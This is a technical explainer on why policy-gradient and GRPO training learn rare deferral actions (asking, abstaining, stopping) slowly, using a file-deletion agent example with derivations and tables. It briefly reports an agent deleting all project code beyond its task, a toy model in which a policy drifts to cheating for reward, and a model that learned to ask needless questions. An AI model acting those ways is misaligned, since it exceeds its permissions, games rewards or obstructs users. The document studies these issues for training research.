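# Policy-gradient training and rarely sampled deferral actions

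## Deferral actions and how reinforcement learning changes their probability

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate written examples. Many of the scores measure whether the model finished a task correctly. Sometimes, though, a good assistant should delay the task or leave it unfinished by asking a question, waiting for confirmation, admitting that it does not know, or stopping. These outputs are called deferral actions. The algorithm learns only from outputs the model has actually produced, so if the model almost never defers, the algorithm gets little data on whether deferring scores well.

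An agent is a language model connected to tools that act on a computer. Suppose its user writes "delete the old backups", and two folders fit the description. One holds copies that nobody needs, and the other holds the only surviving copy of last year's accounts. The agent can delete a folder, ask which one the user means, or stop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and attributed 50 of them partly to an agent acting more widely than its task required. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project code.

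Researchers define deferral differently. In *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark for tool-using agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count refusing, asking for clarification or otherwise withholding a critical action as deferral when going ahead would be wrong, harmful or unjustified. They fail an agent that halts silently, because its user learns nothing. The broader term "deferral action" includes silent halts.

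### Policy, rollout, reward and entropy

The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over what to output next. Suppose the backup agent, given this request many times, deletes a folder in 98% of cases, asks in 1% and stops in 1%. Each attempt, from the request to the final output, is a rollout, and a grader assigns it a number called the reward.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), sets out the usual formal description, in which each action is a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the reward is typically zero until the last token, when the whole output receives one score. Asking a question is therefore a sequence of actions. The agent can phrase its question in thousands of ways, and the 1% is the sum of their probabilities. Theorists often simplify this. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special abstention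 token to the vocabulary, which ends the output at once, triggers a fallback such as handing the query on, and earns a fixed reward. This makes the mathematics tractable but ignores how a real model words its question and whether the grader recognises it as one.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. It is the sum of −p ln p over the options, where p is each option's probability. The backup agent's 98/1/1 split has an entropy of 0.11, compared with 1.10 if it chose the three options equally often. The entropy in training logs is usually averaged over tokens rather than over decisions like these. A sharp fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

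### The policy gradient and the group-relative advantage

The basic learning rule comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who called it REINFORCE. After each rollout, every weight w in the network changes by

Δw = α × (R − b) × ∂ ln π(y) / ∂w

Here α is the learning rate, R the reward, b a baseline, and π(y) the probability the policy gave to the output y that it produced. The last factor is the direction to move the weight to make y more likely. The term in brackets is the advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than the baseline. The update makes y more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Williams proved that if every weight has the same learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. On average, the updates therefore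 move the policy towards higher scores without any model of why some outputs score well.

A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves that average unchanged, and a good one reduces noise. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the short proof that the average is unchanged. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so adding a constant to every reward pushes some probabilities up and others down by amounts that cancel.

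In the simplest case, the agent makes a single choice between asking a question, with probability p, and deleting without asking. The logistic function converts an adjustable number, the logit, into p. Williams's formula changes the logit by α × advantage × (1 − p) after a rollout with a question, and by −α × advantage × p after one without. With p = 0.01, a question with an advantage of +1 raises the logit by 0.99α, while a deletion with the same advantage lowers it by 0.01α. One such question therefore raises the logit as much as 99 such deletions lower it. But this increase occurs only when the agent asks, which happens in 1% of rollouts, so questions raise the logit by an average of only 0.0099α per rollout.

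Language-model training long relied on PPO, an algorithm that takes its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt (64 in their mathematics run) and compares them with one another:

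Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A rollout's advantage measures its reward relative to the other rollouts in its group of G. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a polite opening sentence or to a command that deleted a folder. If all G rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and this zero-variance group adds nothing to the reward gradient.

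Clipping also affects the update by removing the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

### When deferring pays

A binary reward gives a deferral the same score as a failure. A ternary reward has a separate value for deferring, often with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compare the two on a group of two responses, an abstention and a false answer. Both responses earn −1 under the binary reward, but the abstention scores higher under the ternary reward.

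The same comparison works for a larger group. Suppose the backup agent produces eight rollouts: three delete the right folder, four delete the wrong one, and one asks.

| Outcome | Rollouts | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage | Binary reward | Binary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the right folder | 3 | +1 | +1.21 | +1 | +1.29 |
| Asks | 1 | 0 | +0.13 | −1 | −0.77 |
| Deletes the wrong folder | 4 | −1 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.77 |

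With the binary reward, training discourages asking the question exactly as much as losing the accounts. With the ternary reward, it weakly encourages asking. But the question's advantage would have been −0.13 if one of the four wrong deletions had been correct, so a single group gives a noisy estimate of whether asking is worthwhile.

The exact condition takes one line of algebra. Let q be the chance that acting turns out right, with +1 for right, −1 for wrong and r for deferring. Acting earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so deferring pays when 2q − 1 < r, that is, when

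q < (1 + r) / 2

With r = 0, the break-even point is a half. An agent choosing at random between two folders is right half the time, so guessing and asking have the same expected reward, and any positive r makes asking better. In the binary case, where r = −1, the break-even point is zero, so deferring never has a higher expected reward than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a classifier should decline when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining and an error costs 1. Setting c = (1 − r)/2 recovers the formula above.

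A symmetric score suits file deletion poorly, because a mistake may be permanent while a question takes the user ten seconds to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) analyzes a version in which a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

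The break-even rule describes the best policy under a given reward, but training may not find that policy, and the group-relative advantage can remove information about the size of reward differences. He and colleagues show that in a group with only two distinct rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between them. If one rollout in eight asks a question and the other seven delete the wrong folder, the question's advantage is 2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. With this division, the size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups with at least three different rewards, which is why He and colleagues drop the division.

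Even so, models respond to r in roughly the direction the rule predicts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" choice. At r = −0.5 the break-even point is 25%, which blind guessing already achieves, and neither model ever abstained. At r = −0.25, 0 and 0.3, the weaker model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on 7%, 78% and 100% of questions, and the stronger Qwen-3-4B abstained on 6.5%, 16% and 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough. Still, Granite seems to have abstained too often at r = 0.3, because the rule justifies abstaining on every question only if the model has less than a 65% chance of answering each one correctly.

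### Three reasons why a model may not learn to defer

A model that finishes training without asking or abstaining may have got there by any of three routes, and they call for different remedies.

If the reward treats asking a question as a failure, training will remove that behavior however often the model samples it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer, and notes that such grading also gives no credit for requesting clarification. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which scores a software patch by whether it passes the tests. These are evaluations rather than training rewards, but much reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check. The reward has to change, because more exploration would only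 give the model more chances to learn that asking fails.

**Deferring would increase the reward, but the model does not sample it.** The reward is sound and asking is the better choice under the break-even rule, but the rollouts contain no questions to reinforce. If the model asks in 1% of rollouts, about 92 in 100 groups of eight contain no questions. Jha and colleagues attribute a failure on open-ended mathematics problems to this. Granite abstained on 0.03% of those problems before training, even though the prompt offered the option. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.25, it never abstained and got 34% wrong. With the same r, the same model kept some abstentions on the medical questions, where it had started at 6.6%.

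The usual remedies aim to make the model sample deferral more often. An exploration bonus adds reward for outputs that are uncertain, novel or seldom tried. A supervised warm start fine-tunes the model on written examples of deferral before reinforcement learning begins. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know", it later abstained on 39% of the mathematics questions, under a harsher r of −0.5. This suggests that rare sampling was the obstacle, but accuracy was also far lower than without the warm start, at 35% against 66%, and a less capable model has more reason to abstain.

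**The model samples deferral, but acting has a higher expected reward.** If the folders' dates make clear which backups are old, an agent that checks them will be right 95 times in 100, and a question wastes the user's time. Training should then make questions rarer. Under the ternary reward, Wei and colleagues found that the share of abstentions fell during training in groups that contained both an abstention and at least one correct answer. However, the reward may not reflect what the user wants. If the grader gives the same −1 for losing the accounts as for deleting a spare copy, training can make deferral rarer even when the user would have preferred it.

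A falling deferral rate alone cannot show whether the model samples deferral too rarely to learn it or whether acting has become the better choice. In Jha and colleagues' mathematics run, accuracy rose from 46% to 66% while abstention fell from almost zero to zero, so acting had become the better choice on some questions. To show that sampling is the obstacle, an experiment must first establish that deferring would have scored higher on the prompts where the model acted. It must then show that the model starts to defer once it samples deferral more often during training, with the reward and the model's competence held constant.

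### Kinds of evidence

Derivations show exactly what follows from stated assumptions. For example, Che and colleagues prove that a learner following the gradient can drift towards refusing everything where a rational agent would answer selectively. Their proof assumes that answering every prompt loses points on average, that abstaining is a discrete choice, and that all prompts share one bounded readout of confidence. They note that a generic Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, falls outside their theorem for full text outputs. They also ran live training experiments.

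Training logs record what happened in an actual run. For example, He and colleagues tracked the share of groups with one, two or three distinct rewards, which shows how often the reward carried a signal. Such a log gives little information about deferral unless someone also counted the questions and abstentions in the rollouts. An average entropy curve can't replace that count.

Controlled training runs change one part of the setup, such as r or the warm start, and compare the resulting models. They come closest to isolating a cause, provided the change does not also alter accuracy. Most use small models and short questions, a very different setting from that of an agent with access to someone's files.

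Observations of agents are the most realistic evidence and the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one on which it should hold back. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. The gap was 37 percentage points on ambiguous requests, the category closest to the example of the two backup folders. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, did slightly better at holding back than at acting (79.0% against 76.5%), so the imbalance is not inevitable. Because the benchmark tests finished models, its scores can't show whether a developer rewarded completion alone or rewarded questions that the model never sampled.

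## Theory: why a rarely sampled action learns slowly

If the backup agent asks a question instead of deleting in 1% of its rollouts, the grader scores one question for every 99 deletions. How much this slows learning depends on the softmax, which turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities.

### Probability times advantage

Suppose the policy chooses among a few options, and each option a has its own logit θ(a). The softmax gives the option the probability

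π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

where the sum runs over all the options b. If option b earns r(b) on average, the policy's expected reward is V = Σ π(b) r(b). A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other option b at the rate π(a)π(b). Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂V/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) × (r(a) − V)

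The term in brackets is the option's advantage, so the expected update to the option's logit is the learning rate times the option's probability times its advantage. At a probability of 1% and an advantage of 0.9, the logit moves by 0.009 per unit of learning rate. At a probability of 50% and an advantage of 0.1, it moves by 0.05, more than five times as far.

For tasks with several steps, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula multiplied by how often the policy reaches the situation. If the backup agent finds two matching folders in 5% of its rollouts and asks in 1% of those, its questions have a weight of 0.05%.

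### How long a rare deferral takes to learn

The earlier agent, which only chooses between asking (with probability p) and deleting, has a single logit z. D is the average reward for asking minus the average reward for deleting. The policy's average reward is the average reward for deleting plus pD, so asking has an advantage of (1 − p)D. The expected update to z is p(1 − p)D. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.0099 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%.

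To turn this into a learning time, treat training as continuous and measure time t as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Since p = exp z / (1 + exp z), the factor p(1 − p) equals 1 / (exp z + 2 + exp(−z)), and the update rule becomes

(exp z + 2 + exp(−z)) dz = D dt

At p = 50% the logit is zero. Integrating from the starting logit up to zero gives the time T:

D × T = 1/o − o + 2 ln(1/o), where o = p₀/(1 − p₀) are the starting odds of asking

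When p₀ is 1%, 1/o is 99, so D × T = 99 − 0.01 + 9.19 = 108.18. When p₀ is 10%, D × T = 9 − 0.11 + 4.39 = 13.28, and when p₀ is 0.1%, D × T = 999 − 0.001 + 13.81 = 1,012.8. The first term dominates when p₀ is small, so a deferral that starts ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to learn.

| Starting rate of asking | Time to reach 50%, policy gradient | Time to reach 50%, supervised examples of asking |
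|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13/D | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108/D | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013/D | 7.9 |

The last column shows what happens if the developer instead trains on written examples of questions. Supervised training follows the gradient of ln p, which is 1 − p for this logit. This gradient is close to one when asking is rare, so the time needed grows only logarithmically with how rare asking is at the start.

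The deferral rate also rises very unevenly. From a start of 1%, the policy gradient takes 51 of its 108 units to reach 2%, and 95 to reach 10%. A plot of the rate would look flat for most of the run and then climb steeply, so a flat curve is weak evidence that deferring doesn't improve reward.

The number of units the agent needs is inversely proportional to the reward gap D. If a deletion is right 30% of the time and the rewards are +1, 0 and −1, deleting earns −0.4 on average, so D is 0.4 and the agent needs 270 units instead of 108. This calculation holds D fixed, but in a real run the agent may also get better at picking the folder, which shrinks D and can make it negative before asking becomes common.

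Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies nearly the same law to the training of a large language model. Its version describes the log-odds of a behaviour and has an extra factor of two, because the logits of the alternatives fall while the logit of the behaviour rises. Using a few dozen scored groups, the developers measured how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much higher its rewards were than those of the alternatives. They fitted one learning constant on a single run. A companion equation for the reward predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. The behaviour equation also predicted whether certain misbehaviours would grow or shrink when the reward changed.

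This correlation supports the general form of the law in large-scale training, but it concerns reward gains and does not test whether very improbable actions take a long time to learn. Reflection AI's initial policy rarely abstained, so the developers fine-tuned it on examples of abstaining before starting reinforcement learning.

### When all the likely outputs score alike

A language model can phrase a delete command in many ways, and if both candidate folders are the wrong ones, every phrasing earns −1. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the model's outputs barely vary. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the output length and on how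 sensitive the logits are to the weights. The bound holds no matter how far the average reward is from its maximum, and a similar bound holds for PPO.

Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve this problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt with little reward variation still contributes next to nothing compared with the other prompts.

Reinforcement learning can be slow even when the model doesn't have to sample a good output to learn from it. Razin and colleagues showed this on image and text classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, and then, for some inputs, rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training got there quickly. For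 a simplified linear model, they proved that the time to learn the right label grows at least as fast as 1/σ² under reinforcement learning, where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, and at most as fast as ln(1/σ) under supervised training. The table above shows the same pattern, because σ² is p(1 − p) when there are two fixed rewards one unit apart.

The evidence from text generation is correlational. Three of the seven datasets in the benchmark contained many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied, and reinforcement learning did worse relative to supervised training where such prompts were more common. On one of the three, the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after a supervised phase. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not beat the default settings.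 A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, recovered 96% of the reward. The language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are very small by current standards, and the tasks did not involve deferral.

Low reward variation is enough to slow learning, but learning to defer can be slow even when rewards vary widely. The earlier agent, which deletes the right folder 30% of the time, has a reward standard deviation of about 0.9, so the gradient for the prompt can be large. Nearly all of that gradient affects which folder the agent deletes. The logit for asking still moves by only 0.0099 × 0.4, or about 0.004, per unit of learning rate. A developer who checked only reward variation would miss this problem.

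### What finite sampling changes

So far the updates have been exact averages. A real run estimates them from a few rollouts, and most of those estimates contain no information about a rare deferral. At a 1% deferral rate, 53% of groups of 64 rollouts contain no deferral. At 0.1%, 94% contain none.

In a group without questions, a baseline equal to the group's average makes the advantages sum to zero. Each deletion moves the asking logit by −p times its own advantage, so these movements cancel exactly and the logit stays where it was. Learning then comes in jumps. If a group of eight contains one question that scores 0 and seven deletions that score −1, the averaged update raises the logit by 0.11 per unit of learning rate, about eleven times the exact gradient at p = 1%. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation would change the size of the jump.)

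Because so much depends on single samples, luck can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose deletions are right 30% of the time, so that asking is the better choice. In a group with one question and seven deletions, there is a 13% chance that at least four deletions are right. The question then scores below the group's average, and training makes asking rarer. A rare action recovers from this more slowly than a common one because it takes longer to be sampled again, and the update has just made that wait longer.

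A low baseline causes a different problem. Suppose there is no baseline, a deletion earns 0.5 and a question earns 1. At p = 1%, every deletion lowers the asking logit by 0.005 and every question raises it by 0.99. The average update is positive, at 0.00495, but 99 rollouts in 100 lower the logit even though asking earns more. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour, in which the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever action it sampled. To separate this effect from noise, the paper compared a baseline above the variance-minimising one with a baseline below it, chosen so that the gradient estimates were equally noisy. The learning curves still differed. The lower baseline made the agent commit to the actions it sampled, and the higher one made it more likely to try others.

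Larger batches reduce the noise but don't increase the size of the average update. A higher learning rate does increase it, but also magnifies the effect of each unlucky sample.

### Likelier actions gain faster

An agent usually has more than one alternative to deferring. The backup agent could also inspect the folders' dates before deleting, which might score as well as asking. If it does, the two options have the same advantage, and the more probable one gets the larger update, which raises its probability further.

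Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, published a toy model of this feedback on the forum LessWrong. The policy is a softmax over three actions, two of which share the highest reward. The logit of each of these two actions rises at a rate equal to the action's probability times their shared advantage A, so the logarithm of the ratio π(1)/π(2) changes at the rate A × (π(1) − π(2)). A is positive as long as the worse third action keeps some probability. If action 1 starts out more likely than action 2, the ratio therefore grows for the whole run. Geodesic credits an earlier proof of this result to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026).

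The effect can be large. Suppose an agent starts out asking 1% of the time, inspecting the dates 5% of the time and deleting blindly 94% of the time, and that asking and inspecting earn the same reward. Under the exact gradient, exp(−θ) for asking minus exp(−θ) for inspecting stays constant, so we can solve for the whole path. Asking first rises to almost 3%, because blind deletion loses probability to both alternatives, and then falls. By the time blind deletion is down to 1%, inspecting is at 98% and asking at 0.6%. The ratio of inspecting to asking has grown from 5 to 1 to about 155 to 1, even though both had the same expected reward throughout.

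In this example the user loses little, because inspecting works as well as asking. The user loses more if the grader gives the same score to two behaviours that the user values differently. For example, an agent that picks a folder by a rule of thumb may score as well on the training tasks as one that asks, and then fail on tasks where the rule gives the wrong folder.

Two equally good actions that start out equally likely stay equally likely under exact gradients, but sampling makes one more likely than the other. When Geodesic simulated repeated runs from the same symmetric start, different runs ended up favouring different actions, depending on what they happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced this variation between runs.

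The group also modelled a case where an honest attempt solves 80% of tasks and a cheating one always scores, so cheating has a slightly higher expected reward. When cheating was rare enough at the start, the policy learned honest work first. It moved to cheating with further training, because exact gradients eventually favour the action with the highest reward. Similarly, if deferral earns only slightly more than guessing, training could end before the policy learns to defer.

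The model covers three actions, one task and one way of parameterising a policy. Geodesic states that the model does not prove that language models behave this way, and lists many actions, other parameterisations and several simultaneous tasks as open extensions.

### Parameters shared between prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns about asking in one place affects asking in others. Suppose deferring is better than acting by 1 on 10% of prompts and worse by 0.5 on the other 90%. If a single logit sets the deferral rate everywhere, its expected update is p(1 − p) multiplied by

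0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35

Training lowers the probability of deferring on every prompt, including the 10% where deferring is better. No amount of exploration would help, because never deferring is the best setting for a single logit shared by all prompts. With a separate logit for each prompt, the logits would rise on that 10% and fall on the rest, and the average reward would be 0.10 higher than from always acting.

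Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. In a simple intermediate case, the deferral logit is the sum of a shared term and a specific term that applies only to the 10% of prompts where deferring gives a higher reward. Both terms have the same learning rate, and the deferral probability starts at 1% on every prompt. At first the shared term falls at a rate proportional to 0.35 and the specific term rises at a rate proportional to 0.10, so deferral becomes rarer even on those prompts. Solving the two equations shows that its probability there drops to about 0.4% before recovering, and takes roughly four times as long to reach 50% as it would with a separate logit. A run that stopped early would end with less deferral on those prompts than it started with, even though the network could distinguish them from the rest.

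A shared term can also do the opposite damage by making the model less likely to give answers it would have got right, as in the drift towards total refusal that Che and colleagues prove. With one free logit per prompt, by contrast, they show that each prompt settles on the correct decision as the KL penalty becomes weak. Near zero probability, the gradients of both the penalty and the reward fade. *Physics of RL*, an online essay about when reinforcement learning produces models that habitually reason about getting reward, treats sharing as a matter of degree. In its equations, when a behaviour increases in one environment, it also increases by a smaller amount in similar ones. Its author says the assumptions behind these equations may be unrealistic, and no one has measured how strongly deferral transfers between environments.

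There is direct evidence that asking spreads between tasks, although in the other direction. Reflection AI trained a model partly on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks, some of which required it to question a simulated user. The model then started asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced the problem by penalizing needless follow-ups and asking for clarification instead of answering.

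Shared weights also qualify the earlier claim that a group without deferrals teaches nothing about deferring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact expression for how any trait of a model's outputs changes in one update. Let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability, and let s be 1 if the output defers and 0 otherwise. The change in the deferral rate is the covariance of ω and s. If no possible output defers, s is always zero and the rate can't change. But if some possible outputs defer, an update can change their probabilities even when the model sampled none of them, because they share weights with the outputs it did sample.

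Training can also change a trait that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with suggested answers in the prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing. A deferral rate could drift in the same way if deferring correlates with something that raises or lowers the reward, such as hesitant reasoning.

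### Convergence is guaranteed, but it can be slow

Softmax policy gradient provably converges to the best action, so when deferring is the best action, the policy should eventually learn it, however rare it was at the start. But the guarantee allows this learning to be very slow. Agarwal and colleagues proved convergence in 2019, and Mei and colleagues showed that after t updates, the shortfall in expected reward is at most a constant divided by c²t, where c is the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training. The guarantee holds because c is always above zero, but if c is 0.01, the factor 1/c² is 10,000.

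That factor comes from an upper bound, and actual runs can be faster. In the two-choice calculation above, the time grows as 1/p₀ rather than its square. Still, Mei and colleagues give an example where learning is slow. Three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to the best one after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. At the swapped start, the best action has the larger advantage (0.85 against 0.75), but the second-best is five times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy comes to choose the second-best action almost always, then shifts to the best one slowly because their rewards differ by only 0.1. Asking could easily be the action worth 1.0 while a decent guess is worth 0.9.

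The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for every action in every situation, and training that covers every situation. Mei and colleagues give an example in which the training distribution leaves out one situation and the policy never improves there. If no training prompt is ambiguous, a policy with separate logits for each situation won't learn to ask about ambiguous prompts.

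Learning can be slow even when every action starts at equal probability. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), Li, Wei and colleagues constructed a task with at most three actions per situation, a uniform starting policy and exact gradients. The number of updates needed still grows at least exponentially with the task's effective length, which is how many steps ahead rewards count.

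The task is a chain in which the best action at a given point is rewarded only after the policy has learned the right actions at lower-numbered points. Until then, the best action looks worse than the alternatives, so training keeps lowering its probability. Each point takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two points before. Ignoring constants, if one point takes 1,000 updates, the point two later takes about 32,000, and the point two after that takes 5.6 million. This is a worst case built by hand, and nobody has shown that language-model training resembles it. But a similar mechanism could plausibly affect deferral. Asking which folder to delete leads to reward only if the agent then acts on the answer. If it hasn't learned to do that, questions earn no reward, and training makes them rarer before they can become useful.

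The 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* presents the two theorems together and attributes slow progress in both cases to a near-zero probability on the best action.

In theory, the natural policy gradient avoids this slowness. It removes the action's probability from the update, so each logit rises in proportion to its action's reward. In the two-choice case, the probability of asking would go from 1% to 50% in 4.6/D units of time instead of 108/D. Li and colleagues note that the method's convergence time grows only polynomially with the effective length of the task, and that PPO is based on it.

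The improvement depends on knowing the reward of actions that the policy hasn't sampled. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the natural gradient uses rewards estimated from the policy's own samples, the policy can settle permanently on a worse action. Suppose every deletion earns a positive reward and lowers the asking logit by 0.1. The probability of asking then shrinks so fast that an agent starting at 1% has about a 90% chance of never asking, even in an endless run. Under the ordinary policy gradient, a deletion lowers the logit by an amount proportional to the probability of asking, so that probability shrinks slowly enough that the agent is certain to ask eventually.

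The paper also proves that, without outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that learns from its own samples either improves no faster than 1/t or has some chance of never finding the best action. The proofs assume noise-free rewards and a small set of discrete actions.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a good baseline can fix the natural gradient. If the baseline is the policy's true average reward, it includes the rewards from questions the agent might have asked. Ordinary deletions then score slightly below the baseline, and each one shifts the policy slightly towards asking. GRPO's baseline can't do this in a group without questions, because it averages only the rewards of the sampled deletions.

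Models sometimes learn actions that they almost never took before training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared the probabilities of puzzle moves before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning per puzzle. On easier puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it raised the probability of moves that had been nearly absent, but also reinforced some wrong moves.

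One possible explanation is that an action can be rare overall but common after a rare line of reasoning. If the backup agent notices the second folder in 2% of rollouts and asks a question in half of those, it asks in 1% overall. Noticing the folder also helps the agent delete the right one, so training can reinforce noticing through successful deletions, and questions may become more common as a side effect.

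## Theory: when every rollout in a group earns the same reward

Rollouts in a group are most likely to all earn the same reward on tasks where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Asking or stopping would help the user most on the tasks it always fails.

### Why equal rewards cancel

If all G rollouts earn the same reward c, their mean is also c, and the numerator of every advantage is c − c = 0. The standard deviation is zero as well, which would leave 0/0, so implementations add a tiny constant ε to the denominator. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the result as

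Aᵢ = (c − c) / (0 + ε) = 0

The algorithm multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and adds the results. Every advantage is zero here, so the sum is zero whatever the value of c. The rewards therefore have no effect on the backup agent, whether all eight rollouts end in flawless deletions or all eight lose a set of accounts. A KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still applies to the group.

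When the rewards take two values and do differ, the size of the update depends on how evenly they split. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a group with k successes produces exactly the update

√(k(G − k)) / G × (mean direction of the successes − mean direction of the rest)

where a rollout's direction is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. In a group of eight, the factor in front is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one, and zero for none or eight. Under a binary reward, a deferral belongs to "the rest". The formula averages it with the wrong deletions, and the update moves the model away from both.

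### How often it happens

Let q be the share of rollouts that succeed on a given prompt. If the rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability q^G and all G fail with probability (1 − q)^G. Under a binary reward, the probability of a zero-variance group is therefore

q^G + (1 − q)^G

With G = 8, the chance that every rollout in a group earns the same reward is 0.8% when the model succeeds half the time, 5.8% at a success rate of 30%, 66% at 5% and 100% at zero. Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that most groups have zero reward variance when the success rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight, or 4.2% for groups of sixteen.

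With a ternary reward, the rollouts in a group can also earn the same reward by all deferring. If the model defers with probability p, the probability that all G rollouts earn the same reward becomes q^G + p^G + (1 − q − p)^G. On an impossible task q is zero, so the group's rewards have zero variance unless it contains both a deferral and a failure.

The probability that a group contains any deferral is

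1 − (1 − p)^G

At the Granite model's starting abstention rate of 6.6% on medical questions, 42% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one abstention. At its starting rate of 0.03% on mathematics problems, 0.24% of groups would. At a rate of 1%, 7.7% of groups would. These figures assume that every prompt has the average rate. If the abstentions cluster on a few prompts, fewer groups contain one.

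### Groups of eight on the backup task

Suppose the agent asks a question in one of the eight rollouts in a group. In one version of the task, neither candidate folder is the right one, so the other seven rollouts all delete something they shouldn't. In the other version, two of the seven find the right folder. As before, asking earns −1 under the binary reward and 0 under the ternary one.

| Group | Reward | Question | Wrong deletion | Right deletion |
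|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question, 7 wrong | Binary | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 question, 7 wrong | Ternary | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| 1 question, 5 wrong, 2 right | Binary | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 question, 5 wrong, 2 right | Ternary | +0.44 | −0.73 | +1.60 |

In the third row, for example, the mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.75 = 0.87, so the question's advantage is (−1 + 0.5)/0.87 = −0.58.

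Under the binary reward, then, the model learns nothing from asking on the impossible task, and learns not to ask on the one it can sometimes do. The formula from the previous section, probability times advantage, gives the average size of this push. A question earns −1 and the policy averages 2q − 1, so the update is

p × (−1 − (2q − 1)) = −2pq

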